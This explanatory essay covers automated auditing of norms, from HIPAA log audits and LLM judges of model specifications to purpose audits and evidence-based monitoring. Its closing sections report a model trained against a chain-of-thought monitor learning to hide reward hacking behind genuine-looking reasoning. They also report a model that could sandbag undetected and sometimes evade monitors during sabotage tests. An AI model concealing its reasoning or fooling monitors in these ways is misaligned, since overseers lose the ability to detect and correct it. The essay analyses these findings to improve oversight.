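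Rice's theorem does not apply to a present-day language model without tools, because the model accepts inputs of limited length and performs a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. An overseer could in principle try every input, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 pieces, too many to ever test. An agent that can write files, run code and continue indefinitely is closer to the unrestricted programs that the theorem covers.

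The replies seem right that the result rules out only an algorithm that can correctly classify any AI system. Developers might still be able to build a system with proven limits, though nobody knows how to do this for a highly capable one. An overseer would also have to use judgement to define "harm" before any algorithm could check for it.

### An audit that returns the open questions

A norm that needs judgement usually also contains parts that a program can decide. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm, *reduce*, that decides these parts and returns the rest to a human auditor. The paper applies it to the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the American law that governs when hospitals may disclose health information, among other things.

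The basic statements in a policy, called atoms, are either objective or subjective. A program can decide an objective atom, such as whether Bob sent a message to Alice, from the log or by calculation. A subjective atom, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious, needs human input. Some subjective atoms are factual questions that a program in 2011 could not reliably answer, such as whether a message written in ordinary language contains a certain medical record.

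Each atom in the log is true, false or unknown. The algorithm replaces the known atoms with their values and leaves the unknown ones in place. If a rule applies to every message or every request, the algorithm finds the cases in the log and writes out the rule for each. It also keeps a copy of the general rule for cases that may appear later.

One of their examples requires a hospital's records department to answer a patient's request for her own information at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. A first audit on day 7 finds no reply and returns an obligation to answer by day 33. On day 11, Bob, who works in the records department, sends Alice a message. A second audit confirms Bob's role, the recipient and the date, and returns a question that amounts to this:

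`Bob's message contains Alice's record
AND answering was not feasible on day 3
AND answering was not feasible on day 7`

The log has entries only for days 1, 3, 7 and 11. If somebody later adds an entry for day 5, the algorithm will output a question about that day too. If the auditor finds that Bob sent the wrong file, the hospital can still comply by sending the right one by day 33, provided it was not feasible to send it earlier.

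Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes and that the formula it returns is equivalent to the original policy for any extension of the log. They also prove that the formula contains no atom that the log already settles. The auditor therefore doesn't have to repeat any of the program's work.

The program can sometimes reach a verdict even though the policy contains a subjective atom. Another rule allows a hospital to send health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. If the recipient is not the patient's doctor and the patient never consented, the hospital has broken the rule whatever the purpose was, so nobody has to decide what counts as treatment. This verdict depends on a complete log. If a consent form might be missing, the program cannot reach a verdict.

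### How much of the health-privacy rules a program can settle

Garg and colleagues counted the atoms in their formal version of HIPAA's 84 clauses on transmitting health information. Of 881 atoms, 578 were subjective, or about 66 per cent. They estimate that modest changes, such as standard message formats, would allow a program to settle 402 of these, leaving 176 for people, or 20 per cent of the total. With these changes, the clauses divide as follows:

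| Share of atoms a program can settle | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but less than 80% | 29 |
| Some, but less than 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

Five of the six clauses at the bottom contain only one atom, so a person has to decide the entire clause. A program can fully audit the 17 clauses at the top.

These figures describe the text of the law, not an auditor's workload. A hospital might apply one clause thousands of times a day and another once in ten years. Garg and colleagues note that a more accurate estimate would require real data on how often each clause applies. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), the later conference paper, reports that the algorithm ran fast enough for practical use, but on simulated logs. In *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues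 then developed a version that monitors events as they arrive. It ran up to 6.5 times as fast on HIPAA rules, again with synthetic data. Faster software does not change the share of questions that need a person, which matters more than speed.

Reducing the number of subjective atoms from 578 to 176 may also have a drawback. In Garg and colleagues' examples, the sender labels each message with its purpose and the kind of information it contains, and the program reads the labels. They acknowledge that a label may not match the content. A program that relies on labels therefore checks a substitute norm, based on what the sender declared. This saves an honest hospital a great deal of work, but a clerk can hide a disclosure by mislabeling it.

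### Language models as judges

Developers now often give the remaining questions to a language model, because it can read ordinary text and costs much less than a human auditor. The most direct tests of this approach use model specifications, in which AI developers describe how their models should behave. The rules in these documents range from a limit on the length of a refusal, which is easy to check, to requirements for objectivity or for optimism within reason.

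*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of 118 statements, one model wrote 20 test prompts, the tested model answered them, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied. For example, a prompt testing the statement "be rationally optimistic" might come from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The judge should reject an answer that guarantees success.

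The researchers argue that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own specification when the developer's own model is the judge. By this measure, Anthropic scored about 82 per cent, OpenAI 76 and Google 64. The researchers selected prompts to produce a mixture of compliant and non-compliant answers, so the percentages do not estimate how often the models break their rules in normal use. Each company's models were also judged against a different document. Google's was a set of 23 rules for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow.

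A model might be too lenient when it judges answers from its own developer's models. Ahmed and colleagues also averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies, and the scores changed little. This makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the results, but all three judges could still make the same mistake.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that a specification handles badly. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as a request for a one-paragraph promise, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve a company's costs, and collected answers from twelve models. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given the full OpenAI specification and classified answers from OpenAI's five models as compliant,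 non-compliant or ambiguous.

Of 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1 per cent as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5 per cent, and Gemini 36.5 per cent. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5 per cent of answers and with Gemini on 72.4 per cent, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8 per cent.

The number of violations therefore depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' verdicts. Among requests on which OpenAI's models differed most from one another, all five models failed in 9.7 per cent of cases if a majority of judges had to object, and in 49.4 per cent if one objection was enough. Both counts used the same answers and the same specification.

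### Correcting agreement for chance

An agreement rate of 76.8 per cent sounds high, but two judges who paid no attention to the answers would also agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two judges, corrects for this:

`kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The rates that Zhang and colleagues report for o3 and Gemini correspond to this table for every 1,000 answers:

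| | Gemini flags | Gemini passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3 flags** | 244 | 111 | 355 |
| **o3 passes** | 121 | 524 | 645 |
| **Total** | 365 | 635 | 1,000 |

The judges agree on 244 + 524 = 768 answers. If each had flagged the same number at random, both would have flagged about 0.355 × 0.365 × 1,000 = 130 answers and passed about 0.645 × 0.635 × 1,000 = 410. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement on about 540 answers, which gives a kappa of:

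`(0.768 − 0.540) / (1 − 0.540) ≈ 0.50`

The judges achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The same calculation gives 0.44 for Claude and Gemini and 0.34 for Claude and o3. For all three together, Zhang and colleagues report 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two judges. Researchers conventionally call this "moderate" agreement.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be very low even when judges almost always agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people checked whether legal analyses contained certain steps of reasoning. Their exact agreement was 97 per cent, but their kappa was only 0.14. The steps were nearly always present, so chance agreement was about 96.5 per cent, which left little room for the judges to do better than chance. The paper calls the low kappa an artefact of how common the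 steps were.

That explanation is correct, but the 97 per cent figure should not reassure an overseer much. If nearly all the test cases comply, the judges have had few chances to show they can recognise a violation. A better test set would contain enough violations to measure that ability directly.

### Agreement with people

Two models may agree because they make the same mistakes, so researchers also compare them with people. The most useful studies measure how well people agree with each other on the same task, since a model can hardly be expected to match people who disagree.

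*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people judge whether responses committed particular violations listed in a rubric, and two people judged each of 90 responses. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested whether models follow norms of research integrity, and three people judged 997 of the responses. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified what models do when a user disagrees with them. One person labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of these. One of the hardest labels, which had four options, recorded what happened to the disputed claim.

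| Study | Kappa, people with people | Kappa, model with people | Kappa, model with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 | – |
| *SciIntBench* | 0.88 | – | 0.94 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, disputed claim | 0.54 | 0.52 | – |

In *EUDAIMONIA*, the main judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but another model, GPT-5.4, reached only 0.60. In *SciIntBench*, the two model judges agreed with each other more than the people did. Two models with similar training may have learned the same reading of the rules, so their higher agreement does not show that they are more accurate than the people.

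Other results vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that model judges agreed with experts 66 to 96 per cent of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83 per cent. *EADC* (2026) compared a model's compliance scores with human scores on 36 responses and found a weighted kappa of 0.79, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones. That sample is too small to show how the judge handles rare kinds of violation.

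Good agreement on one set of cases may not carry over to another. The healthcare review cites a model whose agreement with people (kappa) was 0.78 when it validated ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. In *SciIntBench*, people agreed least, both with each other and with models, on prompts that disguised the improper request. An agent that deliberately breaks a rule has a reason to disguise the violation.

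### A faulty judge or an indeterminate norm

When judges disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the norm may have no settled meaning for the case. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements they examined to different readings of the specification rather than to oversight.

Careful people could take either side in two cases where the model judges disagreed. In the first, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The o3 judge passed the answer because it contained no false statements, but Claude flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. In the second, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini accepted the refusal as polite resistance to something against the user's interests, while Claude's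 verdict was that the user was entitled to have her own family's text rewritten.

But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Claude flagged 12.6 percentage points more answers than o3, so the two had to disagree on at least that share. They disagreed on 32.5 per cent in total, so more than a third of their disagreement reflects Claude's greater overall strictness, which a developer might reduce by adjusting the judge's instructions. Zhang and colleagues point out that no judge was strict in every context, but one judge can still be stricter than another on average.

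An overseer can run further tests to tell the explanations apart. A judge that gives different verdicts when asked twice about the same answer is unreliable, whatever the norm means. If several people independently agree and the model does not, the model is probably wrong. If experts still disagree after reading one another's reasons, the norm is probably indeterminate.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* shows why the second test is useful. On the disputed claim, the judge model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so the paper attributes much of the difficulty to the fine distinctions between the four options. But when both people chose the same option for a response, the judge matched them only 44.9 per cent of the time, so it had difficulty even where people could evidently apply the distinctions. With only two options, whether the response kept or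 dropped the claim, the match rose to 85.2 per cent.

Disagreement can also come from missing facts. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), volunteers saw only the text of AI sessions and tried to tell genuine compliance with instructions from false or partial compliance. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.13), and by majority vote they identified none of the 15 compliant responses, though the task was deliberately difficult. If an instruction requires an agent to open every file before it answers, someone who reads only the answer can't tell whether it did. A log of opened files would help more than a better judge or a clearer instruction.

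Agreement among judges does not prove that a norm is well written. An OpenAI rule on preventing imminent harm requires the model to add a disclaimer and give only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could save a life. The judges applied the wording correctly, so the fault was in the rule.

### Clearer wording and precedents

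Clearer wording can turn a question of judgement into one that a program can answer. Under OpenAI's rule on refusals, the model should briefly apologise and say that it can't help, typically in one sentence. Ahmed and colleagues found this rule straightforward to judge. But a sentence limit is a poor substitute for a rule on tact, since a short refusal can be rude. The CPR example shows how badly a precise rule can fail in a case its author did not foresee.

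Sharper definitions will not resolve a conflict between two rules. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that could serve either research or harm. If the model answers, it may break a safety rule, and if it refuses, it may break the rule to assume the best intentions. Until the developer decides which rule takes priority, a judge could justify flagging any response, including a refusal.

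Precedents are useful where nobody can foresee enough cases to write a definition. Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang (2021), in *Automating Audit with Policy Inference*, propose a system that adds an auditor's rulings to the policy a program checks, so the program can settle later cases of the same kind. They tested it on synthetic medical records and HIPAA rules.

The hospital could do the same with beds. When a nurse rules that a model is too narrow for the orthopaedic ward, the program records the model, the ward and the ruling. It can then reject the next order for that model on that ward without asking her. A bed two centimetres wider still needs a new ruling, unless she gave a minimum width as her reason. If she did, the program can apply that minimum to every bed, but it may reject a narrow bed that would have been suitable for some other reason.

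Precedents therefore reduce the questions that reach the nurse but don't eliminate them. Her mistakes also become precedents, so the hospital needs a way to overturn a ruling and recheck the orders that relied on it. Applying the examples in a model specification is less mechanical, because a model has to judge which example a new case resembles.

### Promising a procedure with a measured error rate

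For a norm in this grade, an operator can promise to follow a stated procedure and publish its error rate, but not to reach the correct verdict every time. To measure the error rate, the operator needs a sample of cases that people have judged without seeing the model's verdicts. It should report missed violations and false accusations separately, because when violations are rare, a model that never flags one still has a low overall error rate.

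With both error rates, the operator can estimate how common violations are even though many individual verdicts are wrong:

`violation rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)`

Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of violations, wrongly flags 10 per cent of compliant answers, and flags 12 per cent of all answers. The estimated violation rate is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 2.5 per cent. In 1,000 answers, the judge would catch 22 or 23 of the 25 violations and wrongly flag about 97 compliant answers. Fewer than one in five flags would identify a violation, so the flags would be a poor basis for penalties, but they are useful for choosing which answers a person should read.

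The rates also depend on whose verdict counts as correct. The operator can check the judge's verdict on a date of birth against the civil registry, but for "suited to the ward" it can only measure how often the judge disagrees with a named person or panel. If the panel's members agree on 80 per cent of cases, the operator should publish that figure too and treat the remaining cases as unsettled, not as the judge's errors.

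Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that AI developers should describe how they make their models follow a specification and report how far they succeed. OpenAI took a step towards this with the tests announced in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which measure how well models follow its specification. An adherence score is hard to interpret without the error rates of the judge that grades the answers. A score of 95 per cent could mean that the model breaks a rule in one answer in twenty, or that it never breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags one answer in twenty.

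The hospital cannot promise that every bed suits its ward, but it could promise that a program will compare every equipment order with earlier rulings and that a nurse will decide the cases without a precedent. A second nurse could decide one in ten of those cases again, without seeing the first ruling, and the hospital could publish how often the two disagreed.

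## Norms checked through indirect evidence

A monitor cannot observe a purchasing agent's reasons for choosing a supplier, so it has to check a rule that the choice be based on price and quality through indirect evidence, such as a series of expensive orders. The same is true of norms about beliefs and sincerity, and of norms about acts that take place out of the monitor's sight. Such evidence usually only makes a violation more or less likely, but occasionally it leaves only one explanation, and the monitor can be as certain as if it had watched the act.

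### Working out an act that nobody saw

The authorities can't watch a black-market deal, but they may detect the money laundering that follows. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) uses this example to introduce a monitor that infers unseen actions from their effects. The monitor has a list of possible actions, with what has to be true before each one and what becomes true after it.

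In their main example, three robots move between six offices, and a norm forbids a robot to enter an office occupied by another robot. Every robot moves at every step, but cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. In the first step, the cameras record only robot 1, moving from A to B. In the second, they record robot 3 leaving A.

From this the monitor can establish two violations. Robot 3 left A in the second step, so it must have moved there in the first, and robot 1 was in A when the first step began. Robot 2 could leave D only for A or E, and other robots occupied both, so either move broke the norm. Criado and Such call the first violation "identified", because the monitor can determine which act broke the norm, and the second "discovered", because it can determine only that some act did. A monitor that used only the recorded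 moves would have detected neither.

One version of their method lists every combination of moves that fits the observations and accepts only the moves that appear in all of them. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so a quicker version examines each robot's options separately. They tested the quick version on simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, which moved at random:

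| Corridors with cameras | Violations detected from recorded moves alone | Identified by reconstruction | Also discovered | Total with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% | 95% |

In small buildings, where the exhaustive search was feasible, the quick version did about as well. In a more complicated simulation with many norms and actions that depended on one another, the exhaustive search detected 21 per cent more on average.

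Reconstruction works best when agents have few options. In large buildings with only as many corridors as offices, a robot seldom had a choice. The quick version of reconstruction identified 98 per cent of violations there, compared with 51 per cent from recorded moves alone. When corridors connected every pair of offices, it identified 49 per cent and discovered another 7 per cent, compared with 42 per cent identified from recorded moves alone.

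The method never accuses an innocent robot, as long as the monitor's list of possible actions is complete. If somebody opened a door between D and the empty office F without telling the monitor, robot 2 would have a lawful move, and the monitor might falsely accuse it. Even when the monitor correctly detects a violation, the robot may not be to blame. Robot 2 had no lawful move in the first step, and Criado and Such point out that such cases may reveal a badly designed norm.

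The hospital could use the same reasoning to look for purchases made with the payment card, which bypasses its order book. Suppose the stockroom holds 400 boxes of gloves on Monday and 900 on Tuesday, and the order book has no order for gloves. If purchases are the only way that gloves reach the stockroom, somebody bought 500 boxes without using the order book. At 12 euros a box, they cost 6,000 euros. A single order of that size would exceed the limit, but the agent may have placed two lawful orders of 3,000 euros each, so the stock count proves the purchase but not a violation.

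### Acting for a purpose as following a plan

Privacy laws often limit the purposes for which somebody may use information. Under HIPAA, a physician may use a patient's record for treatment, but not for gossip. The log contains the physician's acts but not the reasons for them, and the HIPAA audit algorithm in the previous section left questions about purpose to a person.

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes a definition of purpose that a program can use. An act is for a purpose if the agent chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible. The act need not succeed, since a test can be for diagnosis and still find nothing. It also need not be the only way to achieve the purpose, but leaving it out of the plan must make the result worse.

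In one example, a hospital physician takes an X-ray of a patient and sends it to his own private practice, which offers a special analysis. He says he needed the analysis for a diagnosis, but an auditor suspects he wanted the fee.

The auditor first builds a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the acts available in each, the probabilities of their results, and a score for how well each act serves the purpose. In this model, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise the physician has to send it away for analysis, which leads to a diagnosis 80 per cent of the time. A diagnosis scores 12, and everything else scores 0.

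Each step of delay multiplies a score by a discount factor below 1. If the factor is 0.9, a physician with a clear X-ray scores 12 by making the diagnosis at once and 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 by sending the X-ray away first. Nobody planning only for treatment would send it. The auditor then compares two sets of behaviours:

`behaviours that could have produced the log`

`behaviours that fit a best plan for treatment`

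If the sets do not overlap, the physician was not acting for treatment. A log therefore proves a violation if it shows that he sent away a clear X-ray, but it is inconclusive if the X-ray was unclear, because a physician who wanted the fee could have done the same.

The auditor can't use this test unless the log records whether the X-ray was clear. If the log contains only "took X-ray, sent X-ray, made diagnosis", both explanations fit, and the auditor can't reach a verdict. A person may also have to judge whether the image is clear, so an audit of purpose can depend on a question that a program cannot decide.

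Tschantz and colleagues implemented the test as a program called AUDIT. It computes the best score obtainable from each situation, then goes through the log one act at a time and reports a mismatch if an act was impossible, scored less than the best alternative, or was superfluous. When AUDIT can only approximate the scores, it allows for the error and reports only mismatches that are certain, so approximation can make it miss violations but not report false ones.

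### What an audit of purpose can prove

A rule may allow information only for certain purposes, or forbid it for a particular one. The same comparison proves opposite things about the two kinds of rule:

| Rule | No plan for the named purpose fits the log | Such a plan fits |
|---|---|---|
| Use the record only for treatment | Violation | Undetermined |
| Do not use the record for profit | Compliance | Undetermined |

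Tschantz and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to prove compliance with the first rule, because an agent's acts will nearly always also fit some forbidden purpose. They think this matters little, since an agent whose acts all fit a plan for treatment is at worst doing the right things for the wrong reasons.

I think this is right for most rules about medical records. It also limits what a dishonest physician can gain. If he sent every X-ray to his practice, the first clear one would expose him, so he can safely collect fees only on the tenth of his patients who need the analysis anyway. (The paper claims that a physician interested only in profit could follow the honest plan in full, but under its own scores he would earn more by sending clear X-rays too.)

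The defence is weaker when two options serve treatment equally well and a second purpose decides between them. Suppose two outside practices are equally good, and the physician always refers patients to the one he owns. Each referral fits a plan for treatment, so the audit finds no violation, even though a rule on conflicts of interest would target this conduct. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, an earlier report by Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), acknowledges that most people pursue several purposes at once, which can make it hard to determine which purpose an act was for.

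A proof of violation also depends on the auditor's model. Suppose a second opinion improves the quality of a diagnosis from 12 to 14. Sending out a clear X-ray for a second opinion then scores 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, which is more than 12, so the log that had proved a violation is now consistent with planning for treatment. The auditor has to choose the value for the improved quality, and the verdict changes at about 13.3. The model also assumes that the physician plans perfectly, so an honest physician who overlooks a fracture in a clear image and asks for help will fail the test.

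The planning definition seems to match ordinary usage. In a survey, Tschantz and colleagues compared it with the older idea that an act is for a purpose if it furthers that purpose, and people's answers fit the planning definition much more closely. But the survey tested what people mean by "purpose", so it is not evidence that real physicians plan as the model assumes.

The AUDIT program can also help before anyone acts. A regional store of medical records could run it on simulated logs and use the results to write a procedure for physicians. Suppose reading a person's record would improve that person's care by 10 points, but the physician has only a 5 per cent chance of ever treating them. Reading the record is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average. If the physician could gain 1 point by spending that time on medical literature, reading the record is not part of a best plan for treatment.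 The store might therefore allow physicians to read the records of people who are not their patients only when a future visit is very likely. This procedure is a substitute norm that an honest physician can follow without building a model.

Some rules restrict the use of a single fact. *Formalizing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, gives the example of a website that promises not to use gender in its marketing. Of its three advertisements, A works best on women, C works best on men, and B works moderately well on everyone. A website that doesn't know the visitor's gender does best with B, so showing A or C is evidence that it broke the promise. If it shows B, the auditor finds no violation, even if the website looked up the visitor's gender and then chose not to act on it. Their later paper, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, develops this approach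 with models that explicitly represent what the agent knows.

### Purpose as a business process

Modelling every employee's best plan would be a lot of work for a company with thousands of transactions a day. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2018) propose a simpler method in *On Purpose and by Necessity*. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a company to collect personal data only for stated purposes. Purposes are not written into program code, but companies already describe their work as business processes, such as "purchase" or "mass marketing". Basin and colleagues treat each process as a purpose and record which data it collects and which it uses.

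Their example is an online shop with four processes:

| Process | Data collected | Data used |
|---|---|---|
| Register customer | Contact details, card number | None |
| Purchase | Order | Contact details, card number |
| Mass marketing | None | Contact details |
| Targeted marketing | Profile | Contact details, order, profile |

A program can derive the privacy notice from the last column, with one statement for each use, such as "We use your contact details for mass marketing". It can also compare an existing notice with the table. If the notice leaves out a use, customers haven't consented to that use. If the notice lists a use that never occurs, the shop is asking for more consent than it needs.

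The program can also detect some unnecessary data. If the shop gave up targeted marketing, no process would use the stored orders, so the shop would have no ground for keeping them. If a customer withdraws consent to marketing, no process that needs the profile can start again, so the shop has to delete the profile.

A program cannot determine from the table whether the data a process uses are necessary. The shop uses card numbers to collect payment, but it could send invoices instead. The program also cannot check the content of messages. An employee could use the mass-marketing process to send a delivery notice or to ask customers for their votes, and the data flow would be the same. Basin and colleagues therefore add a step in which a person approves each text.

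These checks also apply to the company's description, and somebody has to establish that the software matches it. No program can do this in every case. An analysis may miss a data flow and so hide a use without consent, or it may report a flow that never occurs.

The two methods therefore catch different violations. The table shows that a shop has no declared purpose for keeping old orders, which no employee's log would reveal. But it doesn't reveal that an employee opened a neighbour's order out of curiosity, because the purchase process allows access to orders. An auditor who models that employee's job might find that no plan for completing a purchase includes opening an order delivered months ago.

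### Beliefs and sincerity

A similar elimination can work for beliefs, but only when the belief would affect what the agent does. Suppose the hospital forbids its purchasing agent to lie to suppliers, and the agent tells a glove maker that a rival has offered 800 euros. The mailbox contains every quote the agent received, and the lowest is 870. If the agent had no other source, it had no basis for the statement. But it may have misread 870 as 800, in which case it made a mistake and did not lie.

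Conduct can help to distinguish a lie from a mistake. An agent that believed it had an offer of 800 euros would be unlikely to pay 850 for the same gloves an hour later. The purchase would not prove a lie, because the agent might have learned of its mistake in between or doubted the rival's delivery date. Each piece of evidence like this makes a lie more likely, and the auditor needs a way to work out how much more.

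### How much one sign proves

Suppose that 1 per cent of the agent's orders favour a supplier improperly. A price well above the market rate is a sign of this, and it appears in 90 per cent of improper orders and 5 per cent of proper ones. In 10,000 orders, the numbers are:

| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Proper | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

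Only 90 of the 585 flagged orders are improper, so a flagged order has about a 15 per cent chance of being a violation. The sign is much more common among improper orders, but there are 99 times as many proper orders that can produce false alarms.

The same result follows from odds. The strength of a sign is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often it appears in violations than in other cases:

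`odds after the sign = odds before × (rate in violations / rate in other cases)`

Here the odds start at 1 to 99 and the ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so the odds become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 per cent. The starting rate matters as much as the sign does. If one order in ten were improper, the probability that a flagged order was a violation would be 67 per cent, and if one in a thousand were, it would be less than 2 per cent.

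A second sign of the same strength multiplies the odds by 18 again if it is independent of the first. The odds become 324 to 99, a probability of about 77 per cent. In the 10,000 orders, both signs would appear in 81 improper and about 25 proper ones. Acting only on orders with both signs avoids most false alarms but misses 19 violations instead of 10.

Two signs of an improper order are independent if, among proper orders, those with the first sign are no more likely than the rest to show the second, and the same is true among improper orders. Signs often fail this test because they share an innocent cause. For example, the two signs might be that the agent paid a high price and collected few quotes. During a shortage of gloves, prices rise and fewer suppliers make offers, so an honest agent will show both signs.

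The next table gives the effect on 10,000 orders. It assumes that the second sign appears in 90 per cent of the improper orders that already have the first, and varies how often it appears in the proper ones that do:

| Second sign among proper orders with the first | Proper orders with both signs | Probability that an order with both is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 25 | 77% |
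| 20% | 99 | 45% |
| 50% | 248 | 25% |
| 90% | 446 | 15% |

In the last row, the second sign is equally common in both groups, so it adds no evidence. An auditor who assumed independence would still report 77 per cent. The hospital could avoid this error by comparing each price with what other hospitals paid that week, which removes the effect of a shortage from the first sign.

These rates are hard to measure. Finding that a sign appears in 90 per cent of violations requires a set of known violations, but the norm is in this grade because its violations are hidden. The hospital could use cases that came to light, but those may be clumsier than the ones that stayed hidden. It could also instruct a copy of the agent to favour a supplier and see which signs appear, but an agent following instructions may behave differently from one that favours a supplier unprompted.

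If signs are equally common in violations and in other cases, no quantity of them helps, and the norm is unverifiable.

### Written reasoning as a sign

Many AI models write out a *chain of thought* before they act. If the purchasing agent writes that it should pick a supplier because the supplier's agent promised it a favour, the hospital has evidence it could not get from an order book. OpenAI tested this kind of monitoring with 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone.

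Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out how much such reasoning can help. They consider a monitor that has to predict whether a model's output will have some property, such as code that passes its tests by cheating. The *uplift* is the improvement in accuracy that the best possible monitor gets from reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. It has an upper limit:

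`0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 × I)`

Here, I is the *mutual information* between the reasoning and the property, given the prompt. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property, in units called nats. If I is zero, reading the reasoning doesn't help predict the property. If I is 0.02, it can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The limit is loose. For a yes-or-no property, the best monitor without the reasoning is already right at least half the time, so accuracy can't improve by more than 50 points anyway, and the formula gives a tighter limit only when I is below 0.125.

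Their second result is that reasoning can help the monitor only if it carries information about the output. Even then it may not help, because the information may be about something other than the property being monitored. A plan that lists a program's function names, for example, makes much of the code predictable without giving any hint that the code cheats. Anwar and colleagues therefore see only mixed support for the argument that reasoning is a good basis for monitoring whenever a model needs it to do the task. Needing it ensures that the reasoning carries information about the output, but not necessarily about the property that matters.

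Real monitors do worse than the best possible one for two reasons. A monitor may fail to understand what the reasoning implies about the output, which the paper calls the *information gap*. Or it may misjudge the property even when it knows the output, which is *elicitation error*. The paper predicts that elicitation error is the larger problem for current models, and gives the example of monitors distracted by a misleading justification. A larger monitor or more computing time may reduce elicitation error. If a model writes in a private code, using the same model as its own monitor removes the information gap but not elicitation error.

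The paper also reports experiments in which a model's reasoning became less useful as evidence. In one, the researchers trained a model on difficult mathematics problems with a flawed scoring system that accepted any negative number as correct. A second model checked the reasoning for signs of cheating, and its verdict formed part of the reward. The first model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then give a negative answer. A sign may become less informative once somebody selects agents for not showing it. In some experiments, reasoning became less revealing even without this pressure. Rewarding reasoning that made the output more predictable helped prevent both problems.

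This analysis covers only properties of the output, so it excludes motives that leave the output unchanged. If the agent would have chosen the same supplier on price alone, its written reasoning may be the only evidence of another motive, and an overseer can't check that reasoning against the agent's actions.

### GPT-6 Astra

A model's reasoning is more trustworthy as evidence if the model can't easily choose what to put in it. OpenAI had found that earlier reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing "a substantial decrease"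 compared with previous models.

In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. Sincere effort is hard to check because a wrong answer from a model that can't solve a problem may look just like one from a model that pretends it can't. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests the risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

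OpenAI adds that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The two findings are difficult to combine because, to the extent that the flags depend on written reasoning, a model that reveals less of its misbehaviour in that reasoning will receive fewer flags, even if it misbehaves as often. In the table of 10,000 orders, if the sign appeared in 45 per cent of violations instead of 90, the monitor would find 45 of the 100 violations instead of 90. The probability that an unflagged order was a violation would rise from about 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. These rates are invented and are not estimates for Astra, but they show why an overseer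 needs to know the detection rate before treating a fall in flags as evidence of better behaviour.

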